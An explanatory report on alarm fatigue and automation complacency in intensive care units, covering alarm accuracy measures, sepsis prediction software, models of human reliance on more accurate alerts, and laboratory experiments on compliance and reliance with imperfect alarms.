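# Alarm fatigue and over-reliance on alerts in intensive care: how a more accurate alarm can still worsen outcomes

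## What intensive care alarms do and how their accuracy is measured

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital ward for patients whose heart, lungs or other vital organs are failing or may soon fail. Machines at each bed continuously measure heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure, and some do part of an organ's work. They sound an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit. Most of these alarms call for no change in care. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) puts the share that is false or clinically insignificant as high as 85 to 99 per cent. Staff who work among these alarms may come to answer slowly or not at all, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. US records from 2009 to mid-2012 link late or wrong responses to 80 deaths.

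Hospitals have tried to make the alarms more accurate, and they are now adding software that estimates which patients will get worse in the coming hours. But even a more accurate alarm can harm patients, because of how staff adapt to it.

### One patient's bedside

A patient on a ventilator after major abdominal surgery, for example, is also connected to a bedside monitor. Electrodes on the chest pick up the heart's electrical activity, a clip on the finger estimates how much oxygen the blood carries, and a thin tube in an artery measures blood pressure beat by beat. The ventilator, which pushes air into the lungs, has its own alarms. According to *The HEV Ventilator*, a paper on a ventilator design, the required alarms cover pressure, volume, oxygen concentration and breathing rate outside their limits, as well as leaks, obstructions and power or gas supply failures.

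Infusion pumps deliver sedatives and drugs that maintain blood pressure. They sound an alarm when an infusion ends, the line blocks or air gets into it. Some of these drugs wear off so fast that an interruption matters almost at once. Waterson and Bedner, two employees of a pump manufacturer, describe the difficulty of telling those urgent alarms from the rest as a key problem for clinicians in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms* (2019).

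Most monitor alarms go off when a measurement crosses an upper or lower limit. *Predictive Monitoring of Critical Cardiorespiratory Alarms in Neonates Under Intensive Care* describes neonatal units where crossing one limit sets off a yellow advisory alarm and crossing a more extreme limit sets off a red critical one. The alarm comes immediately or after a short delay, such as ten seconds, in case the measurement returns to within the limits. Manufacturers set the default limits, which staff can adjust for each patient. Steel, Brindley and Hawryluck (2024) point out in *The Hazards of Monitoring* that manufacturers have reason to set these defaults cautiously, because they face legal liability if a device fails to sound in an emergency and much less trouble if it sounds too often.

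Many people hear each ICU alarm. In a Bern ICU, Naef, Knobel and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of sound pressure levels and sound sources*, recorded fixed monitor alarm volumes from about 64 decibels for an advisory to 72.5 for a crisis. The two beds they studied were in a four-bed room, and staff usually left the doors open. An average of eleven nurses covered the 16-bed ward by day and six by night. About three-quarters of the beds were full, so each nurse had roughly two patients at night. Other units relay alarms further. The Berlin surgical ICU that Poncette, Wunderlich and colleagues (2021) studied in *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* had a central station and two large hallway screens showing all 21 beds. In one of the three São Paulo units in Diekmann, Fernandes and Oliveira (2026), *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a nurse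 or technician watches every monitor from a separate room and telephones the staff at the bedside.

Steel and colleagues list five questions that a nurse who hears an alarm has to work through in order: which patient it is for, which device it comes from, whether it is critical, urgent or neither, whether it calls for action, and if so, what action. The sounds give limited help because they differ between manufacturers and several may overlap. Responding also interrupts other work. Of the 92 nurses and nursing technicians who answered Diekmann and colleagues' questions, 66 said they had broken off another patient's care to attend to an alarm.

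### False, technical and non-actionable alarms

People often call all unwanted alarms "false", but some are technical or non-actionable instead. A *technical* alarm signals a problem with the equipment, such as an electrode that has fallen off. A *false* alarm signals a condition the patient doesn't have, such as low blood oxygen when movement has disturbed the finger clip's reading. A *non-actionable* alarm is true but requires no change in care, such as when a patient's heart rate briefly rises just over the limit while nurses turn him in bed.

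It is harder to establish whether an alarm was actionable than whether it was true. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025), from the Charité hospital in Berlin, gives rules for labelling old alarms from patient records. An alarm counts as actionable if staff stepped up breathing support or changed a relevant drug within a set time afterwards. Examining the patient or moving a sensor does not count. These rules make it feasible to label millions of alarms, but an alarm that staff should have acted on but ignored would be labelled non-actionable, so the labels partly measure how staff responded.

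### Alerts that predict

Here "alert", as distinct from "alarm", means a software message, usually in the electronic patient record, that flags a risk or suggests an action. Alerts are a form of *clinical decision support*, which is software that gives staff warnings, risk scores or advice about a particular patient. A common target is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs.

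The Epic Sepsis Model, from the records company Epic Systems, is a widely used example. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version in emergency departments and inpatient wards at four US health systems, so the results are not specific to intensive care. Every 15 minutes the software combines data from the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, and an alert appears when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

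A nurse can often check at the bedside whether a threshold alarm is correct, because it concerns something happening now, such as a loose tube. A sepsis alert concerns the next few hours, so it may be correct even if the patient looks no different from an hour ago. Staff therefore get slower and less clear feedback on whether to trust sepsis alerts.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

To measure an alarm's accuracy, researchers need a unit to count, a definition of the event and a record of whether the alarm sounded. The unit here is the patient-hour, which is one hour of one patient's stay. The four measures below use an example of 1,000 patient-hours, in 10 of which a patient seriously deteriorates.

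*Sensitivity* is the share of real events for which the alarm sounds. If it sounds in 9 of the 10 hours with an event, sensitivity is 90 per cent. *Specificity* is the share of periods without an event in which the alarm stays silent. If it stays silent in 891 of the 990 hours without an event, specificity is also 90 per cent. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that correspond to a real event, and *negative predictive value* is the share of silent periods without an event.

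If patients deteriorate in 10 of 1,000 monitored hours, an alarm that is 90 per cent sensitive and 90 per cent specific produces 9 true alarms and 99 false ones. Most of the alarms are false because there are far more hours without deterioration than with it. A nurse who answers all 108 alarms finds a deteriorating patient 9 times, so the positive predictive value is about 8 per cent. The table compares this alarm with an otherwise identical one that is 99 per cent specific, and with a ward that has no alarm.

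| In 1,000 patient-hours with 10 events | No alarm | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with an alarm | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Events without an alarm | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 99 | about 10 |
| Positive predictive value | none | 8% | 48% |
| Negative predictive value | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The general formula, with *p* for the proportion of periods that contain an event, is:

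$$PPV = \frac{sensitivity \times p}{sensitivity \times p + (1 - specificity) \times (1 - p)}$$

When *p* is small, the false-alarm term dominates the denominator, so small changes in specificity have large effects on the positive predictive value. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) calculate this effect for general wards, where they estimate about 0.02 deterioration events per patient-day. (An early warning score combines a patient's vital signs into one number.) At 99 per cent sensitivity, lowering specificity from 99 to 96 per cent cuts the positive predictive value from about 66 to 33 per cent.

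A low positive predictive value can be acceptable. The same paper points out that a value of 20 per cent means checking five patients to find one who is deteriorating, which may be reasonable if the check is brief and the danger is death. How low a value is tolerable depends on how many checks staff have time for.

The negative predictive value should be treated with more caution, because it is high whenever events are rare. In the table it reaches 99 per cent even with no alarm installed. Wong and colleagues tested software at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, where 1.8 per cent of the hospital visits they analysed involved sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of those cases, the software had a negative predictive value of 99 per cent despite missing the other 40 per cent. Software that never produced an alert would have scored about 98 per cent. Romero-Brufau and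 colleagues consider the measure useful mainly when staff want to rule deterioration out, and they argue that hospitals do not intend warning scores for that. Accuracy statistics do not show whether staff nonetheless treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear.

### One number for every threshold

An alarm based on a score from 0 to 100 needs a threshold for triggering alerts. Lowering the threshold catches more events but causes more false alerts. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUROC, summarizes this trade-off in one number. It is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to develop sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

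Developers often quote the AUROC, but it doesn't account for how rare the event is, and it averages over thresholds that no ward would use. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two example scores with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.88. At the operating points they pick, the first detects 85 per cent of events but generates 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, only 11 per cent of them correct. The second detects 70 per cent of events with six alerts a day per 100 patients, 30 per cent of them correct. A short-staffed ward might well be better off with the second.

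Measured accuracy depends as much on whether a study counts hospital stays or hourly predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from three Boston-area hospitals, evaluated the same Epic software both ways. When each stay was counted once, using the patient's highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5 per cent. When each hourly score was judged on whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the figures were 0.62 and 4 per cent, or about 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly figures are closer to what staff experience. Published accuracy figures are comparable only if the studies counted the same thing.

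### Acting on an alarm, and acting on its silence

None of these measures records what the nurse does. Weaker responses to alarms are part of what is called alarm fatigue, but when Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, looked for a shared definition of the term in 32 publications, they found that many described it only loosely. Their working definition combines a cause (frequent or non-actionable alarms), a feeling (sensory overload and strain) and a change in behaviour (weaker responses). But a nurse may feel worn out by alarms and still answer each one promptly. Behaviour is what matters for judging patient care, so this report uses *alarm fatigue* to mean a slower or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action.

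Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is taking no precaution while it is silent. Some reliance is unavoidable and sensible. For example, a nurse with two patients relies on one patient's monitor whenever she turns to the other.

Reliance on alarms can displace *independent checking*, which means looking for deterioration without being prompted by an alarm. For example, a nurse might go to the bed, notice that the patient's hands are cold and that he is working harder to breathe, and scroll back through the last few hours of blood pressure. *Automation complacency* is a drop in this checking because staff trust an automated system to catch problems. Steel and colleagues believe something like it already happens, and write that monitoring has sometimes wrongly replaced repeated physical examination,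 though they offer no measurements. In São Paulo, 30 of the 92 staff told Diekmann and colleagues that they saw excessive reliance on alarms to draw attention to patients' problems. These were yes-or-no answers from one hospital, so they can't show how often staff checked patients independently.

*Automation bias*, a problem related to complacency, means following automated advice despite contrary evidence, or failing to act because no advice came. For example, a doctor might start antibiotics because of a sepsis alert although the fever has another clear cause, or see a confused, clammy patient and wait because no alert has appeared. In both cases the doctor has the evidence but gives it too little weight, whereas a complacent doctor never looks for it.

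Fatigue and complacency are easy to confuse because both leave a sick patient unattended. Fatigue is a failure to act on a sounding alarm. For example, the ventilated patient's blood pressure falls and the monitor sounds, but the nurse silences it because she has already silenced the same alarm six times today for nothing. Complacency is a failure to look while the alarm is silent. For example, the patient is bleeding slowly into his abdomen while every number stays within its limits. The nurse would notice his pallor if she went over, but she trusts the quiet monitor and doesn't go. The monitor's log will show the first lapse but not the second, because an alarm sounded only in the first.

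Relying on an alarm's silence also tends to have no visible consequences. In the worked example, the alarm with 90 per cent specificity is silent for 892 hours, and nothing is wrong in 891 of them. A nurse who stopped checking during silent hours could go for weeks without a bad result. Raising specificity to 99 per cent removes about 89 false alarms and gives her good reason to answer the remaining alarms. The alarm still misses one event in ten, and only someone who checks without being prompted will find that patient in time.

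## Theory: how a more accurate alarm can lead to more missed emergencies

An alarm and the nurse who hears it work as a pair, and patients' outcomes depend on how often the pair finds an emergency. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed such pairs in automated factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where a machine monitors a process and alerts a person to a possible problem. Their examples did not include hospitals, but a bedside monitor and a nurse divide the work in the same way.

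Sorkin and Woods used signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to decide whether a signal is present when the evidence is noisy. A heart rate of 115 may come from bleeding or from pain, so any detector needs a cut-off. In their model, the machine and the person each receive a noisy version of the same information, and their errors partly coincide. Designers usually pick the cut-off that best balances detections and false alarms for the machine alone, but Sorkin and Woods found that this cut-off does not give the best result for the machine and person together. The best cut-off depends on how the person monitors and how much other work she has.

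False alarms from a low cut-off take up a nurse's time, because the nurse has to go to the bed to dismiss each one. A nurse with no time to spare starts to answer late or not at all. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, take the 1985 analysis to mean that a person with an alarm can outperform an unaided person only if false alarms are relatively few.

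So far this is an argument for fewer false alarms. A more accurate alarm can still be dangerous because of what the nurse does while it is silent.

### When it makes sense to rely on silence

The distinction between compliance and reliance comes from Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. He asked how a person should respond to a warning, given its error rates. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, summarise his answer as being that, of the two predictive values, compliance should depend only on the positive one and reliance only on the negative one.

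Suppose that a bedside check takes time the nurse could have spent on other patients, and that missing an event is 200 times as bad as making an unnecessary check. A check is then worth making whenever the chance of an event is above 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent. In the 1,000 patient-hours from the previous section, the chance in any hour is 1 per cent, so without an alarm the nurse should check every hour. With the alarm that is 90 per cent sensitive and 90 per cent specific, the chance is about 8 per cent when it sounds and about 0.1 per cent when it is silent, so she should answer every alarm and make no checks in between.

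If her checks never fail, she finds all ten events without the alarm and nine with it, so the alarm has led a sensible nurse to miss one more emergency. It has also saved her 892 checks, which by her own weighting are worth more than four missed events. Whether patients as a whole gain depends on whether she uses that time for something useful, and on whether a missed event is as bad as 200 checks. If it is as bad as 2,000, she should have kept checking throughout.

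If specificity rises to 99 per cent, the positive predictive value climbs from 8 to 48 per cent, but the chance of an event during silence stays at about 0.1 per cent because the alarm still misses one event in ten. On Meyer's analysis, staff should then answer alarms more readily and check patients during silence just as often as before. If staff behaved like this, removing false alarms could not make them less watchful.

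People may not judge an alarm's sound and its silence separately. A nurse who notices fewer false alarms may come to trust the whole device, including its silence, and a laboratory experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues found signs of this. Raising sensitivity, unlike reducing false alarms, does make silence more trustworthy. An alarm that catches 90 per cent of events instead of 80 halves the risk of a missed event in a silent hour, so even a nurse who follows Meyer's analysis exactly may check less often.

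### The chance that someone catches the event

To find out when reduced checking outweighs a better alarm, split the events into those for which the alarm sounds and those for which it doesn't. Let *s* be the alarm's sensitivity, *c* the chance that staff act when it sounds for a real event, and *v* the chance that they find an event by independent checking when the alarm has missed it. The chance *D* that staff catch an event is then:

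$$D = s \cdot c + (1 - s) \cdot v$$

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives the same decomposition for a computer aid that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. The paper separates the person's chance of failing when the machine succeeds from their chance of failing when it fails. Specificity does not appear in the formula, so false alarms affect the number of emergencies caught only by changing *c* and *v*.

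Take an old alarm with a sensitivity of 0.80. Staff act on 90 per cent of its true alarms and find 60 per cent of the events it misses:

$$D_{old} = 0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84$$

The hospital replaces it with an alarm whose sensitivity is 0.90. Staff respond to it just as often, but they have come to trust it and now find only 10 per cent of the events it misses:

$$D_{new} = 0.90 \times 0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$$

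The better alarm leads to 18 missed emergencies in every 100 instead of 16. These inputs are invented to show what is possible. If checking had stayed the same, the higher sensitivity would have raised *D* to 0.87, but the drop in checking lowers it by 0.05, to 0.82.

Setting the two values of *D* equal gives 0.81 + 0.10*v* = 0.84, so *v* = 0.30. Patients are better off with the new alarm if staff still find more than 30 per cent of the events it misses. For the new alarm to do harm, checking has to fall by more than half, which is a large change in behaviour.

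A modest rise in compliance removes the danger. If staff answer 95 per cent of the new alarm's true alarms, they catch 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 of events that way. This exceeds the old total of 0.84, so they would not miss more events than before even if they stopped checking entirely. If *c* is at least 0.933, no fall in *v* can do harm by this route, because the new alarm leaves only one event in ten for staff to find by checking.

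The calculation above counts every ignored true alarm as a missed emergency, but a nurse may still find the patient on her next round. Suppose she finds such patients with the same probability *v*. The old arrangement then catches 88.8 per cent of events. The new alarm, with 95 per cent compliance, catches 85.5 per cent if nobody checks, and it beats the old one only if *v* stays above about 0.23. Independent checking therefore catches more emergencies than the simple formula suggests, because it also finds patients whose alarms staff overlook.

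*v* is also not a fixed property of the nurses, because they and the alarm may tend to miss events in the same patients. Strigini and colleagues express this as a covariance. The chance that both miss an event equals the product of their separate miss rates plus the covariance, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both. If the alarm misses 20 per cent of events and unaided nurses miss 40 per cent, independent errors would mean that both miss 8 per cent, and a positive covariance would raise that figure. An alarm that is good at the cases people find hard could therefore be more useful than one that is more accurate overall.

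For the same reason, *v* can drop even if nurses haven't changed their habits. Suppose the old alarm missed 20 events and nurses found 12 of them. If the new alarm sounds for 10 of those 12, it still misses 10 events, and nurses find only 2 of them. *v* has fallen from 0.60 to 0.20, although nurses check as carefully as before. A low *v* after an upgrade therefore doesn't by itself show that nurses have become complacent.

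### Events that the alarm does not cover

Intensive care alarms cannot, even in principle, detect every emergency that matters, although the argument so far assumes that they could. A sepsis alert is not designed to detect a stroke, and a monitor can miss slow bleeding. For these events sensitivity is zero, whatever the software's published accuracy, and staff can find them in time only by checking patients independently of the alarm.

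Suppose the alarm covers 70 out of 100 emergencies. Before the upgrade, *v* is 0.60, and staff catch 84 per cent of the 70 covered emergencies (58.8) and 60 per cent of the 30 uncovered ones (18), for a total of 76.8. With the new alarm, compliance is 0.95, the level that seemed to rule out harm, but *v* falls to 0.30 for covered and uncovered emergencies alike. Staff now catch 88.5 per cent of the covered emergencies but only 30 per cent of the others.

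| Emergencies caught | Old alarm | New alarm, less checking | New alarm, checking unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the alarm (70) | 58.8 | 62.0 | 64.1 |
| Not covered (30) | 18.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| All (100) | 76.8 | 71.0 | 82.1 |

With the new alarm, staff catch three more of the emergencies it was built to detect but miss nine more of those it does not cover. With these figures, *v* has to stay above about 0.46 for the upgrade to help overall, whereas previously no fall in *v* could have done harm. If *v* falls to 0.30, the new alarm is worse whenever uncovered events make up more than about 13 per cent of the total.

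A hospital that evaluated the new alarm only on covered events would record an improvement from 59 to 62 and miss the loss. Accuracy studies usually score a tool against the condition it predicts, and so do measures such as net benefit, which weigh true alerts against false alerts.

The example uses the same value of *v* for both kinds of event, which may be too pessimistic. A nurse who trusts a sepsis alert might stop looking for signs of infection but still check for a stroke by asking the patient to squeeze her hand. The loss is greatest when one visit serves several purposes, because a nurse who skips the visit to avoid one check also misses the others.

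### Why staff might check less

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how people in industrial plants and on flight decks perform when a machine takes over most of a task and leaves them to watch it. Citing experiments on sustained attention, she noted that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She added that operators will not monitor an automatic system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A nurse who copies vital signs into a chart every hour may do the same.

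Two of her other points concern *c*. The first is that skills decay without use, so a person who rarely has to step in does it worse. She observed that frequent alarms at least give operators practice. The second is that operators need time to build up a sense of the plant's current state. She reports that those running a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. A nurse summoned by an alarm to a patient she hasn't looked at for three hours lacks that feel and may respond quickly but choose the wrong treatment. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

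Economists get a similar result from motives instead of the limits of attention. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) ask whether employees might "fall asleep at the wheel" when AI is more reliable. In their model, an AI system and an employee both look for an organisation's best course of action. The AI finds it with probability *E* and the employee with probability *e*, and a higher *e* takes more effort. Her effort changes the result only when the AI has nothing good to offer, so she gains less by trying as the AI becomes more reliable.

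Their worked version uses a simple cost of effort, *e*²/2. If employee and organisation want exactly the same thing, her best choice is *e* = 1 − *E*, and the chance that one of the two succeeds is:

$$E + (1 - E)^2$$

At *E* = 0.25 this comes to 81 per cent, at 0.50 to 75 per cent and at 0.90 to 91 per cent. Improving the AI therefore makes the pair perform worse at first, and better only once the AI is fairly good. With no AI the formula gives 100 per cent, because the chosen costs imply that an unaided employee never fails. Real nurses do fail, so the example exaggerates the damage. Athey and colleagues also show that a better AI always helps if effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, or if the employee's aims are far enough from the organisation's. Nurses and hospitals both want patients to survive, so in an ICU the effect would depend on how strongly nurses' checking responds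 to the alarm's quality.

The employee in this model knows the AI's reliability exactly, so she checks less because checking is tiring, not because she misjudges the AI. *D* leaves out the cost of her effort. In the same worked example, the payoff minus this cost rises with every increase in *E*, from 0.50 with no AI to 1.00 with a perfect one. The organisation loses because it has no use for the effort she saves, whereas in an ICU that effort may go to another patient.

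*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited capacity who can put the effort she saves on one project into completing others. If she judges the AI's capability accurately, a more capable AI always improves the joint result. If she overestimates it, she withdraws too much effort, and over some range a more capable AI makes the joint result worse. If she underestimates it, the result still improves, but more slowly. In intensive care, the effect of a better alarm would therefore depend largely on how accurately staff judge it, and experience with an alarm that rarely sounds does little to correct their beliefs.

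Two further papers study incentives for people who work with AI outside hospitals. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person may reasonably accept the AI's answer even when her own would more often be right, if the gain is too small to justify the effort of working it out. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) concerns an employer who pays only for accurate results. As the AI approaches perfection, the payment needed to keep people trying grows without limit, because their effort changes fewer and fewer results. But hospitals do not pay nurses per event detected, and professional duty and fixed observation rounds may keep nurses checking when these models predict they would stop.

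Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may do best with an AI that is less reliable than it could be, because this keeps the human alert. Bainbridge had earlier considered artificially raising a machine's failure rate to hold the operator's attention, but called this a mistake because the operator would then stop trusting the system.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Staff who check as much as ever can also do worse with a better tool if they misjudge how much new information it gives them. Suppose a nurse sees a normal temperature and a steady heart rate and thinks infection is unlikely. The sepsis software, which uses the same temperature and heart rate, produces no alert. She takes this as a second opinion and so counts the same facts twice. As a result, she gives too little weight to the patient's new confusion, which only she has noticed.

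Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this matters. A person must choose between two answers, and she and the AI each hold a number of cues, meaning separate pieces of evidence. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. She adds the AI's evidence to her own with a weight *β*, her trust in the AI, where 1 means no discount. A person who ignores the overlap entirely simply adds up the two bodies of evidence. In that case a more capable AI can lower the accuracy of the pair when:

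$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{\beta}{2}$$

Giving the AI full weight is dangerous only if more than half of its evidence is redundant and the AI is also weak compared with the person using it.

In an example with full trust and an overlap of 0.9, a person who is right 76.0 per cent of the time alone drops to 75.1 per cent with an AI that has a little over a quarter as much evidence as she does. Their joint accuracy rises as the AI gets stronger than that, and it passes her unaided accuracy once the AI has 80 per cent as much evidence as she does. The loss in this example is under one percentage point, and it comes from adding a weak AI or making a very weak one slightly stronger. Upgrading a good alert to an excellent one would not cause it. The main analysis also assumes that the two answers are equally likely, which is far from true on a ward, though an appendix extends it to unequal odds.

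Kong and colleagues fitted the model to an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from one of two language models. Accuracy rose from 61 to 82 per cent. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 of the weight it deserved. With trust that low, the condition holds only if the overlap is above 0.86, but the estimated overlaps were 0.07 and 0.13. The workers also took at least some account of the overlap. Double counting was therefore not a practical problem in this experiment, though Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to medicine.

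Overlap may well be higher at the bedside, where software and staff read the same record. But nurses also observe the patient's skin, breathing and behaviour, and most of that evidence is not in the software's data. Double counting would do the most damage if staff looked at the screen and not at the patient, so it is likely to occur alongside reduced checking.

### How fewer false alarms could improve both terms

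All the harmful examples above start from staff who already answer 90 per cent of true alarms. Suppose instead that severe alarm fatigue has left staff acting on only 60 per cent of the old alarm's true alarms, and everything else is as in the example with 70 covered and 30 uncovered events. They catch 60 of 100 emergencies. If a new alarm restored compliance to 90 per cent, patients would be worse off only if it also pushed *v* below 0.09. The more false alarms have worn staff down, the more a better alarm can help and the less likely complacency is to cancel the gain.

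The new alarm might also raise *v*. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces several ways in which an alerting tool can cause people to miss things, starting from the breast-screening aid. In one of them, making the tool more sensitive usually produces more false prompts. The person reading the image spends time and attention explaining each one away, so her own search suffers, and she can miss a cancer without trusting the tool at all. An ICU nurse who spends an hour of her shift silencing alarms has an hour less for the bedside. If the new alarm frees that hour and she uses it to check patients, *v* goes up, and the total in the example with uncovered events could exceed 82.

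Alberdi and colleagues are wary of the word "complacency" because it blames staff. They cite earlier work in which people knew that an aid was unreliable and depended on it anyway, to save attention for other tasks. In their screening study, errors that looked like over-reliance occurred among readers who said they mistrusted the tool. Besides searching less, a reader may need stronger evidence to act without a prompt. For example, she may see a moderately suspicious spot and wait for the computer's marks, when she would have recalled the patient if she had been working without the tool. In the ICU, *v* could similarly fall even if the nurse goes to the bed as often as before, because she does less about what she finds.

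People's caution about machines works against this effect. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier findings that people shift their own threshold towards an aid's verdict, but by less than they ideally should. A nurse who adjusts too little would also be slow to stop checking. Bainbridge held that someone who must notice a rare event quickly needs automatic help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". Unaided people are poor at spotting rare events, so the *v* that a better alarm could reduce may have been small to begin with.

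### What someone would have to measure

A hospital can't tell from theory which of these effects is larger in a given unit. It would need to know *c* and *v* under both the old and the new alarm, the new alarm's sensitivity on that unit's own patients, the share of emergencies the alarm covers, and *v* separately for the emergencies it doesn't cover.

The alarm log provides little of this. It shows when an alarm sounded and perhaps when someone silenced it, but silencing an alarm is not the same as acting on it, so measuring *c* requires a record of what staff did for the patient. Measuring *v* is harder because the hospital must first identify emergencies that set off no alarm. It must compile its list of events from sources other than the alarm and the nurses, such as later operations, scans or deaths, or it will leave out emergencies that both missed. Timing also matters, because *D* counts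 a bleed found after ten minutes the same as one found after three hours.

Missed events are also scarce. At the rates in the previous section's example (10 events per 1,000 patient-hours, one of them without an alarm), a full 20-bed unit would have a silent miss about every two days. Estimating *v* to within ten percentage points would take about 90 silent misses, or about six months of data under each alarm. Simulated emergencies are quicker to collect, but they change behaviour, because a nurse who expects an emergency every hour will keep checking. Strigini and colleagues made this point about trials of the breast-screening aid, whose test images contained a far higher proportion of cancers than real screening, where it is less than 1 per cent.

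The average may also hide a lot of variation. Alberdi and colleagues found that the screening aid reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them for others, although earlier studies had reported that it helped on average or made no difference. An experienced nurse might keep checking after an upgrade while a new colleague, who has never worked without the software, doesn't. Since each patient depends on a particular nurse, *v* would ideally be measured separately for experienced and new nurses.

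Finally, a hospital would have to track how nurses use the time they used to spend on false alarms. If they spend it at the bedside, fewer false alarms improve both terms of *D*. If the hospital instead gives each nurse another patient because the unit is quieter, nurses may do less independent checking even though they are as conscientious as before.

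## Laboratory experiments on how people respond to alarms

Theory leaves open how often people act when an alarm sounds for a real event (*c* in the formula for *D*) and how often they find the events it misses (*v*). Experimenters can measure both because they decide in advance when the alarm will be wrong. Most participants in the experiments below were students doing simulated control-room or flying tasks, and none was caring for a patient.

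### False alarms compared with misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 undergraduates two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to stop a ball from drifting to the edge of a box, and they watched a changing dial below it, pressing a key when the reading left a permitted range. The dial was deliberately hard to read, and the permitted range changed every 30 seconds. A failure, meaning a reading outside the range, occurred in half of the 30-second trials.

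One group had no aid. The other three had a computer voice that spoke when it detected a failure. One group's aid was always right. Another group's aid announced all 40 failures in the 80 test trials but also gave 32 false alarms. The last group's aid gave no false alarms but announced only 8 of the 40 failures. Dixon and colleagues told participants whether their aid was perfect and, if it wasn't, which kind of mistake to expect.

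They scored each group with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone separates real failures from normal readings. Guessing gives 0, and a person who is right on about 93 per cent of both kinds of trial scores about 3. The table shows these scores and how often participants agreed with the aid.

| Aid | d′ | Agreed with correct alarms | Agreed with correct silence | Agreed with false alarms | Agreed with silence when the aid missed a failure |
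|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | | | | |
| Always right | 3.20 | 96% | 93% | | |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 93% | 92% | 35% | |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 100% | 82% | | 5% |

People with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse than people with no aid, although their aid never missed a failure. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to its true alarms, compared with about 0.4 seconds in the other two aided groups. The miss-prone group's score did not differ reliably from the unaided group's.

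Most of the gap in d′ between the two faulty aids comes from unnecessary responses. The two groups caught similar shares of failures. The false-alarm group caught 93 per cent, and the miss-prone group caught about 96 per cent because it responded to every failure the aid announced and found 95 per cent of the others. But the false-alarm group also responded to about a third of its false alarms.

That 95 per cent measures *v*, and it is very high. But these participants knew that their aid would miss failures. It missed 32 of them, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the answer was right. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a person would catch the first miss of an alarm she had learned to trust.

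### How false alarms affect trust in silence

The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a problem, so according to Meyer's analysis, participants should have ignored the dial until the voice spoke. Yet while the aid was silent, they controlled the ball worse than the group with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were still watching the dial. False alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, whereas misses lowered only reliance.

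Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and monitored gauges for system failures. Without an aid, the pilots spent 13.0 per cent of their viewing time on the gauges. An aid that was always right cut this to 5.7 per cent. With an aid that announced nine of the ten failures but also gave three false alarms, they spent 11.3 per cent, almost as much as without an aid.

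This is the most direct measurement here of how much an accurate alarm reduces independent checking, which fell by more than half. The reduced checking did not hurt the pilots' performance, because the perfect aid never failed. When pilots were busy inspecting a target, they detected fewer failures with the faulty aids than with no aid. They detected 92 per cent without an aid, 58 per cent with the miss-prone aid and 42 per cent with the false-alarm-prone one. These percentages are rough, because the groups were small and each pilot met only ten failures.

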